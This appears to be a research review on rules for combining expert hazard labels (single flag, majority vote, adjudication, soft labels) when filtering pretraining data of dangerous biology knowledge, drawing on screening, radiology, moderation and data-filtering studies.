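Experienced reviewers miss fewer relevant studies. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, collected 23 comparisons of one reviewer's choices with those of a pair. The single reviewer missed a median of 5% of relevant studies. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three less experienced ones, one of whom missed 11 of 19 studies in one review. In seven cases, researchers had recalculated the review's combined results without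 the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in three, all screened by the reviewer who had missed 11 of 19 studies.

Later studies found similar miss rates. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports results comparable to the 5% median for single reviewers whose software put the most promising papers first. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a volunteer crowd screened 10,198 records, of which 123 (1.2%) were eligible, close to the 1% prevalence in the running example. The crowd found 109 of these but also passed 586 ineligible records. The researchers partly blame their training module, which had only five practice records.

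A second reader helps less when the abstract leaves out the relevant information. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reviewed three studies, two of which mention uninformative abstracts as a feature of wrongly excluded papers. Hazard labellers could have the same problem if they read only an excerpt. Wang and colleagues also point out that when both reviewers wrongly reject a paper, it drops out of the process and nobody can count the error. The true miss rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than these studies report.

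### When nobody checks the flag

Review teams can tolerate so many wrong inclusions because they read the full papers next and discard the irrelevant ones, which takes a few minutes per paper. Under a plain single-flag rule for hazard labels, nobody rechecks the flagged documents. A wrong label goes into the training data, and the classifier may learn to flag similar documents. One expert's mistake about a routine laboratory method can then lead to the deletion of many papers that no expert has read.

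A vote to keep a paper also means less than a hazard flag because, as Waffenschmidt and colleagues explain, reviewers who are unsure about a paper are supposed to get the full text. Experts who know that their flags will lead to deletions would probably flag less readily, so they might raise fewer false alarms than the screening studies suggest but miss more hazards.

### Uncertain findings on chest X-rays

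The screening studies count label errors but do not train classifiers on the labels. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) tested what a classifier learns when developers count doubtful cases as positive. They collected 224,316 chest X-rays and wrote software that marked each finding in the accompanying reports as positive, negative or uncertain. "Uncertain" usually meant that the radiologist had hedged, for example by writing "possible atelectasis", rather than that two radiologists disagreed. When only one expert flags a document as hazardous, a developer faces a similar choice between counting it as positive under the single-flag rule and counting it as negative by majority vote.

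Irvin and colleagues tried both options and three others. They left the uncertain findings out, replaced them with the estimates of a classifier trained on the clear cases, or made "uncertain" a third class. The reference standard was a majority vote of three radiologists on 200 examinations. The table gives the AUC for each policy:

| Finding | Counted as positive | Counted as negative | Left out | Classifier's estimate | Third class |
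|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 0.899 | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.931 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

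No policy was best for every finding, and the policies' averages were nearly equal, ranging from 0.889 to 0.895. The difference between the best and worst policies was statistically significant only for atelectasis and enlarged heart.

Irvin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how radiologists write. "Possible atelectasis" usually names what the radiologist thinks is most likely, so counting it as positive is mostly right. Radiologists also often write that a shadow may be "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the software marked as uncertain for both. The panel often decided that such images showed atelectasis but not consolidation. Counting uncertain cases as positive therefore added many wrong labels for consolidation, where the share of positives rose from 6.8% to 19.6%. A phrase such as "stable cardiac contours" could describe either a normal or an enlarged heart, so neither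 a positive nor a negative label was reliable.

Lone hazard flags may likewise be more reliable in some fields than in others. For example, toxicologists might usually have good reason to raise one, while virologists might do so mostly out of habit. A developer could adjudicate a sample of lone flags in each field and use the single-flag rule only where most of them are correct. However, the X-ray scores measure only ranking, so they do not show how many healthy patients each policy would flag at a given threshold.

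Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit disease dependencies and uncertainty labels*, tried softer targets on the same data. When they replaced a target of 1 for uncertain findings with random values between 0.55 and 0.85, the average AUC rose from 0.860 to 0.874. Replacing a target of 0 with random values between 0 and 0.3 raised it from 0.858 to 0.871. The AUC fell for some findings, including consolidation in the first comparison and pleural effusion in the second. The random values did not depend on how doubtful a particular image was, so they were not vote shares. The improvement suggests that a developer who wants to act on lone flags could give them a target such as 0.7 instead of 1. However, Pham and colleagues chose their ranges by experiment and tested them on only 200 examinations.

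### One, two or three annotators

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, give a direct comparison of thresholds applied to the same votes. They studied which tweets from one day in 2022 had disappeared five months later. Three annotators had marked scams and adult content in part of the sample, and the team repeated its analysis with labels that required one, two or all three of them. The table shows how much more likely the labelled tweets were to disappear than neutral ones, after adjusting for features of the tweet and its author:

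| Flags required | Scam tweets | Extra chance of removal | Adult tweets | Extra chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 955 | 10 points | 2,037 | 13 points |
| Two | 148 | 29 points | 1,268 | 17 points |
| Three | 34 | 16 points | 797 | 21 points |

The threshold mattered far more for scams, on which annotators agreed poorly (kappa 0.25), than for adult content (kappa 0.71). Requiring a single flag instead of a majority vote multiplied the number of tweets labeled as scams by 6.5 and the number labeled as adult content by 1.6. Of the tweets that at least one annotator flagged as a scam, 85% had only one flag.

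The added tweets also seem to have differed from the unanimously flagged ones. Judging from the averages, tweets with a lone flag in either category were only about 6 points more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Many lone flags may have been wrong, or the tweets may have been less blatant. Removal by Twitter does not prove that a label was right, and users also delete their own tweets. The figure for unanimous scam labels is based on only 34 tweets, so the apparent drop from 29 to 16 points may be due to chance.

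Tonneau and colleagues reached the same main conclusion at every threshold: Twitter removed scams and adult content more often than neutral tweets, with no clear difference for hate speech. But the size of the scam effect varied almost threefold. They did not train a classifier on these labels, so the comparison shows how a single flag changes a dataset and the statistics drawn from it, but not how it changes a filter trained on it.

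### Unanimous machine labels

Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, chose the opposite extreme. They built a classifier to detect unsafe comments in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. They had three large language models label 138,000 forum comments, then compared majority and unanimous labels on 200 difficult comments labelled by their team.

Requiring all three models to agree gave more accurate labels but covered fewer comments. Foo and Khoo preferred accuracy and trained their safe-or-unsafe classifier only on the 99,597 unanimously labelled comments, which discarded 28% of the sample. The unanimous labels were apparently also tested on easier comments, because the accuracy scores covered only comments on which the models had reached a consensus. A hazard filter trained this way would learn from few borderline papers and might miss a lot, as the high-agreement classifiers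 in Uma and colleagues' survey did.

Foo and Khoo originally considered a fourth model, Llama 2, but it labelled nearly everything unsafe. It caught every unsafe comment in the test, but its precision was 73%, only slightly above the 71.5% that flagging every comment would have achieved. The other models had precisions of 83% to 97%. With Llama 2 on the panel, a single-flag rule would have labelled almost the whole dataset unsafe.

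### Cautious experts and larger panels

The single-flag rule in effect lets the most cautious person decide the label, and some people are very cautious. One member of Bazaid and Zubiaga's Moroccan panel flagged 55% of all comments. If one of the three experts in the running example flagged 30% of harmless documents instead of 5%, the false positive rate would rise from 14% to 37% under the single-flag rule, and from 0.7% to 3.1% under a majority vote.

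Supporters of the rule can reply that the most worried expert is sometimes the only one who understands the danger. A high flag rate alone is therefore not enough reason to exclude an expert. Foo and Khoo had better grounds for dropping Llama 2, because they had trusted labels to compare it with and had found that its reasons were wrong. A hazard project could test each expert on adjudicated documents that include many ordinary methods papers.

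Another objection is that larger panels flag more documents, both in the running example and in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial. If a hazard project hires more experts halfway through, its standard becomes stricter without anyone deciding that it should. A filter that deletes whatever any one of several detectors flags also becomes stricter as detectors are added. A developer can avoid this by keeping the panel size constant or by requiring more flags as the panel grows.

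### Making lone flags more reliable

A developer can require a **written reason** for each flag. Foo and Khoo had their language models check each comment against a list of criteria and explain the label. The models were most accurate, and agreed most often, when the prompt included this step along with examples and local context. The step may not have the same effect on people, but a colleague can check a written reason if it is specific. For example, they can compare "This paper supplies a step that earlier papers left out" with the literature, which they can't do with "this looks dangerous".

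*Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* examined when a review team could rely on one reviewer's decision to exclude a paper, taking into account the reasons given. For hazard labels, an expert's reason could likewise determine whether a lone flag stands or needs a second opinion. Requiring reasons could also backfire if busy experts leave doubtful documents unflagged to avoid writing them, so a short list of reasons and a highlighted passage may work better than a full written explanation. The developer would have to store these notes securely, since together they would point to the most dangerous passages in the sample.

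A developer can also count a lone flag only if it falls **within the expert's specialism**. In the earlier example with one specialist and two generalists, this would remove most of the false alarms while losing little recall. No study seems to have tested the idea directly. The nearest evidence is Waffenschmidt and colleagues' finding that experienced reviewers missed fewer studies, but that finding is about experience rather than specialism, and it doesn't cover false alarms. Even the experienced reviewers missed up to 21% of studies in a single screening. The restriction would also leave many fields depending on one person, and if a paper covered both virology and toxicology, someone would have to decide whose field it belonged to.

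Letting a single flag trigger a review, as systematic reviewers do, is the remedy with the most practical support. Tonneau and colleagues did this for hate speech, where the first author checked every tweet that any annotator had flagged as hateful. When they later grouped 423 hateful tweets by number of flags, 169 had only one. The check apparently kept many labels that a majority vote would have discarded, but it also gave one person the final say on borderline cases.

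The running example shows how much a review could help. Suppose that documents with two or three flags count as hazardous immediately, and that the senior expert from the earlier adjudication example reads those with one flag:

| Rule | Hazardous documents caught (of 1,000) | Harmless documents flagged (of 99,000) | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 896 | 718 | 0 |
| Single flag | 992 | 14,120 | 0 |
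| Single flag with review | 987 | 852 | 13,498 |

The review keeps nearly all of the single-flag rule's recall with only slightly more false alarms than a majority vote. If the senior expert upheld 10% of the lone flags on harmless documents instead of 1%, about 2,060 harmless documents would be flagged, still far below 14,120. These figures again assume that the experts make mistakes independently.

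Filter developers can review every lone flag in the training sample because the sample is small, but they can review only a small sample of the documents that the finished filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier flagged nearly 4 million documents at a threshold of 0.5. Reading each one once, at seven minutes per document, would take about 450,000 hours. Social networks have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators reading the tweets that a classifier ranked highest, with three moderators checking each tweet. With the staffing that Twitter had reported, the moderators would have prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hate speech.

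## What published pretraining filters show

Since 2025 several teams have filtered a training corpus, trained a language model on the rest and measured the resulting loss of knowledge. The labels came from existing collections, other language models or a taxonomy of viruses, not from a panel of experts voting on each document, so these experiments give only indirect evidence about the four rules. They do show how much text a strict or a lenient filter removes, and how label errors affect the trained model.

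### One label per paper

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter around WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons of mass destruction. WMDP also comes with two sets of biology papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. One set has 24,453 papers on hazard-related topics, including the papers used to write the test questions, and the other has 66,360 papers on general biology. A paper's label is the set it belongs to. The dataset doesn't record whether the curators disagreed about any paper, so nobody can work out what label a single-flag rule or a vote share would have given.

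Scientific papers alone would have made a poor training sample for a filter that had to read web pages. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and had a larger model label about 75,000 web documents. After they set some documents aside for testing, the training sample looked like this:

| Source of the label | Hazard-related | Harmless | Total |
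|---|---|---|---|
| Curated sets | 15,231 | 59,041 | 74,272 |
| Rewritten versions, with the original's label | 45,801 | 18,575 | 64,376 |
| Language model's judgment of web text | 6,485 | 53,051 | 59,536 |

Only 37% of the labels came directly from the curated sets. Each hazard-related paper also came with three rewritten versions, so the curators' decision to include a borderline paper in that set counted four times. The harmless documents included papers on offensive cybersecurity, because O'Brien and colleagues were looking only for hazardous biology. A developer who reused these labels for a broader filter would train it to treat hacking techniques as harmless.

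### From keywords to a low threshold

The first stage of the filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from the keyword list. On a test sample, this stage had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%.

Neither figure applies to the whole corpus. Just over a third of the test sample was hazard-related, and its web documents were included because they had matched the keywords. The list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in that sample, but only 8.4% of all documents in the main pretraining corpus. Hazardous web pages that used none of the listed terms could not have entered the sample, so the 98% recall figure mostly describes scientific papers and rewritten versions of them.

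The classifier, the filter's second stage, has its clearest effect in the last part of training, which used about 89 million documents with a high share of scientific text. Keywords alone removed 9.4% of these documents. With the classifier checking the keyword matches, the filter removed 5.0% at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.0% at 0.5, so about 2.6 million documents scored between the two thresholds.

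O'Brien and colleagues chose the low threshold because they preferred removing too much to missing hazards, and a developer might choose a single-flag rule for the same reason. The filter also applied a kind of single-flag rule within documents, removing a long document if even one chunk scored high. Each chunk held at most 8,192 tokens, so longer documents had more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless chunk had a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the filter would remove 2% of harmless one-chunk documents but 18% of harmless ten-chunk documents. Harmless book chapters and long review articles would be removed most often, though O'Brien and colleagues do not report removals by length.

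They read a small random sample of what the filter had removed. The sample included a study of hepatitis B patients, a review of whether microbes cause Crohn's disease, a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. They concluded that their filters probably had high false positive rates, but did not measure precision on the real corpus because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult.

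### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each of several versions of the corpus. The table shows average accuracy on four general tests and accuracy on two forms of the hazard-related test, where guessing would give 25%. The first form presents all the answer options together, and the second scores each one separately. "Classifier" means the two-stage filter with a threshold of 0.0105.

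| Filter, main stage | Filter, late stage | Hazard-related, options together | Hazard-related, options separate | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters removed a lot of hazard-related knowledge, and the differences between them are small. The first form of the test has 868 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. In the late stage, using keywords alone removed almost twice as many documents as using the classifier, with little or no further reduction in hazard-related knowledge.

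The experiment is better evidence about broad fields of knowledge than about rare documents, because the test covers general background knowledge. A single document with a dangerous protocol could matter a great deal without changing the score, so the result does not show that borderline documents are hardly worth removing.

The highest average general score among the filtered models is 1.8 points above the unfiltered model's, but nearly all of that gain comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. On MMLU, a broad exam that covers school and university subjects, accuracy was 44.9% without filtering and between 43.2% and 44.8% with it. The other three tests measure common sense and reading, so losing a few million scientific papers would hardly affect their scores.

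O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped with the hazard-related test. Their results therefore cannot show how much legitimate virology the models lost, even though the filter probably removed more harmless text there than in any other subject. In a summary of the work, they wrote that the small effect on most benchmarks had made them worry more about removing too little than too much. That view is reasonable for general knowledge, but much less certain for researchers whose field the filter targets.

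### Anthropic's synthetic test documents

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they generated some with a language model. The model answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless documents, and a version without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. Each document's label followed from the question, so there were no conflicting labels to reconcile. Few, if any, of the documents were borderline cases that experts would disagree about.

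The best classifier on this test, with an F1 of 0.96, was a large model that followed written instructions about what counts as harmful. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small one and tried two ways of adding a second detector.

One version of the filter also flagged documents that mentioned many names from a list of dangerous items. This amounts to a single-flag rule with two detectors, and it did not consistently improve the trade-off between hazardous and harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small model already caught most of what the list would have found. A second expert with the same training as the first might likewise add little to a single-flag panel.

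The other version was a two-step filter that combined the small model with the large one. The language model trained on its filtered corpus did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without filtering, even though the large model's test score suggested the filter would work well. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that written instructions miss distinctions a model can learn from examples. A developer who picks a senior expert to settle conflicts could also be misled by test results if the candidates are tested only on clear-cut documents.

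With the small model alone, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so this was a loss of 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of science, mathematics, code, prose or general knowledge at the threshold they chose. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed about 59–67% of the above-chance score, averaged over the two forms of their test. The models, corpora and questions all differed, and Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the corpus they removed, so these results do not show which filter was better.

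### Papers flagged on any criterion

A screening study of preprints gives a better idea of how much a single-flag rule might remove from the scientific literature. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a server for biology papers that journals have not yet reviewed. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,361. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, based on their titles and abstracts.

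The criteria formed three groups. Nine concerned dual use research of concern, three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five concerned practical details such as quantities and production methods. The model scored each paper three times, and a paper counted as flagged if its average score on any criterion was at least 3. The overlaps that Sharma and colleagues report make it possible to calculate what stricter rules would have flagged:

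| Groups with at least one flagged criterion | Papers | Share of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | 232 | 23.2% |
| Two or more | 64 | 6.4% |
| All three | 13 | 1.3% |

Of the 232 flagged papers, 168 had flags in only one group. Requiring flags in one group instead of two multiplied the number of flagged papers by 3.6, and requiring one instead of three multiplied it by 18. If the 1,000 papers were typical of those that passed the keyword search, and the search missed nothing, requiring one, two or three groups would flag about 1.0%, 0.3% or 0.06% of all the preprints. A prevalence estimate based on such labels therefore depends heavily on how many groups the rule requires.

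The groups differ from three experts because they cover different questions, so a paper can be a serious concern on one criterion and irrelevant to the other 16. False flags still add up across criteria as they would across experts. If each criterion wrongly flagged 1% of harmless papers, independently of the others, 16% of harmless papers would be flagged at least once.

The model also scored the same papers inconsistently. Alpha, which here measures only the model's agreement with itself across three readings of each paper, ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion. It reached Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria. Scores were least consistent for details about how to make or obtain something, which a hazard filter would particularly need to recognise.

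The choice of model also made a large difference. GPT-4.1 gave the selected papers an average score of 1.16, while gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. With a fixed threshold of 3, switching models could change the number of flags as much as replacing a cautious expert with a relaxed one. Sharma and colleagues did not check the scores against human judgments on a large scale, so it is unclear which model was closer to expert opinion.

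### How label errors reach the language model

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of wrong labels in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge from small language models while keeping knowledge of biology. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped some of its decisions at random, so that it kept some medical tokens and removed some harmless ones. Flipping 10% of the decisions, for example, would raise the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

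Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, although further errors mattered less once there were many. Because the flips went in both directions, the experiment does not show whether misses or false alarms were responsible. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied only the misses. They mixed English and Spanish children's stories, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left some Spanish stories unlabelled. When the filter missed even a few of them, the model's Spanish improved quickly. The result suggests that a developer should worry about a rule that leaves many hazardous documents labelled harmless, although Spanish stories are very different from dangerous protocols.

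A lower threshold can make up for some of these errors. Rathi and Radford found that a very aggressive filter could still give a good trade-off between medical and other knowledge if the language model was large enough. Such a filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the other text, but a large model can learn what it needs from the rest. The model also performed worse on everything, so this option suits a developer with data and computing power to spare.

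Their results also bear on whether a classifier can improve on flawed labels. They trained a weak classifier, used it to label new text, and trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when the labels applied to single tokens, but did worse when they applied to whole documents. Experts with a shared blind spot, like a weak classifier, make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so a document classifier trained on their labels may not correct those mistakes.

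### Removing part of a document

When experts disagree about a paper, the dispute may concern only one paragraph. If the filter deleted only that paragraph, a false alarm would remove much less harmless text. Rathi and Radford tested filtering at a still finer level by removing individual tokens from training. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their models retained more biology knowledge than models trained with whole documents removed.

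The difference grew with model size. Rathi and Radford found that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on documents with the medical tokens removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These results measure only how well the models predicted medical text, so they do not mean that token filtering made the model hundreds of times safer than document filtering did.

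Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for sentences or whole documents, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. A developer could therefore start with document labels instead of asking experts to mark every word. However, a machine produced the labels in this experiment, and none recorded a disagreement between experts.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) scored sentences in the collection of hazard-related papers that O'Brien and colleagues used. Every paper in it had a hazard-related label, but Lee and colleagues marked 40.5% of the collection as hazardous at their chosen threshold. This gives some idea of how much a document label can overstate the hazard, though the exact percentage means little because the score came from a comparison with two groups of keywords.

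Finer labels may make the removed knowledge easier to restore. *DETER* describes a related method that trains a model against medical text instead of leaving it out. Applying the method only to medical tokens did less harm to the model's performance in biology than applying it to whole documents, but an attacker could then restore the medical knowledge more easily. Errors in the token labels may explain part of this. Context may also matter, since a protocol with its key terms removed can still reveal a lot about the procedure.

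### A third option for contested documents

An ordinary filter must keep or delete every document. Shilov and colleagues propose a method that can also leave a document "unlabelled" when the classifier is unsure. They set aside a small part of the language model for the unwanted knowledge. Documents labelled harmful can change only that part, documents labelled harmless can change only the rest, and unlabelled documents can change both. After training, the developer erases the part set aside.

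Unlabelled examples of the unwanted knowledge mostly changed the part of the model that the developer later erased, so failing to label some of them did less damage than with ordinary filtering. In a Wikipedia test, the method gave a better trade-off than either a filter that removed only biology articles or one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 6% more computing power to learn general knowledge. A developer could treat documents the experts disagree on as unlabelled, which would preserve the disagreement without a numerical soft label. Shilov and colleagues did not try this with expert votes, and their Wikipedia model had only 254 million parameters.

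In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use separate modules for virology, cybersecurity and other fields. A developer can switch a module off for the public and leave it on for trusted users. When labels were incomplete, this removed the unwanted knowledge far better than filtering did. Using modules would also weaken one objection to the single-flag rule, because a harmless virology paper with one mistaken flag would still be available to approved virologists. Everyone else would lose it, and someone would have to decide whom to approve.

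Lee and colleagues keep the hazardous text in training but put a special marker before hazardous sentences. They then train the model to refuse dangerous questions unless the marker is present. In their main experiment, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. The model still contains the dangerous knowledge, so the method is unsuitable for models that anyone can download and modify.

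### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues list several companies that mention filtering harmful content, but found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also notes that companies' published descriptions of their models often omit how much data they filtered.

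OpenAI is a partial exception. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), it disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its downloadable gpt-oss models by reusing an existing filter. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that companies keep such details secret for competitive reasons and because they fear copyright claims. Publishing a full list of removed documents would also be a security risk, because it would help people find dangerous material. Publishing a rule for settling disagreements between experts would reveal much less, but no developer seems to have done so for its pretraining filter.

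*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes such a rule for a different task. Experts scored plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks without knowing whether a language model had helped to write them. An adjudicator stepped in when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or when two likelihood estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points. A hazard-labelling project could use a similar rule so that its senior experts review only large disagreements. It would need to collect scores, because yes-or-no labels don't show how large a disagreement is.

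### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have trained otherwise identical filters on majority, adjudicated, single-flag and soft labels from the same experts and then compared the resulting language models. Existing experiments vary the detector, the threshold or the unit of text, and use labels with no recorded disagreement, so they cannot show how many more hazards a single-flag filter would keep out of a model, or how much more virology knowledge the model would lose.

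*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right design. It compares protein models that differed only in which virus proteins were excluded from their training data. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did. Hard labels from one panel are nested in the same way, because every document flagged by a majority is also flagged under the single-flag rule.

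In that study the categories came from a standard classification of viruses, so no expert votes were needed. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected other proteins. The loss was uneven across virus families. In the largest model trained without any viral proteins, the retrovirus family accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting viral sequences among the families with enough test data. On a test of how mutations affect proteins, performance for the influenza family hardly changed. Counting the documents each rule removes would therefore not be enough to predict what a language model loses.

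The full experiment would be expensive, but a large developer could afford it. One of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about 15,600 hours of processor time, which would cost roughly $63,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for the same type of processor. Training an unfiltered model and one model for each rule would therefore cost about $310,000, not including payments to experts. Since O'Brien and colleagues' four filters gave such similar results, the developer might also have to repeat each run to detect a difference between the rules.

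A developer could start with smaller models, which take less compute to train. Rathi and Radford detected the effects of different filters in models with up to 521 million parameters by measuring how well the models predicted medical and biological text, without relying on exam questions. A developer could do the same with four sets of labels, adjusting the thresholds so that each filter removed the same amount of text. That would show whether the rules lead to different models or only to different amounts of deletion. The test text would need to include ordinary virology, which O'Brien and colleagues left out of their biology test.
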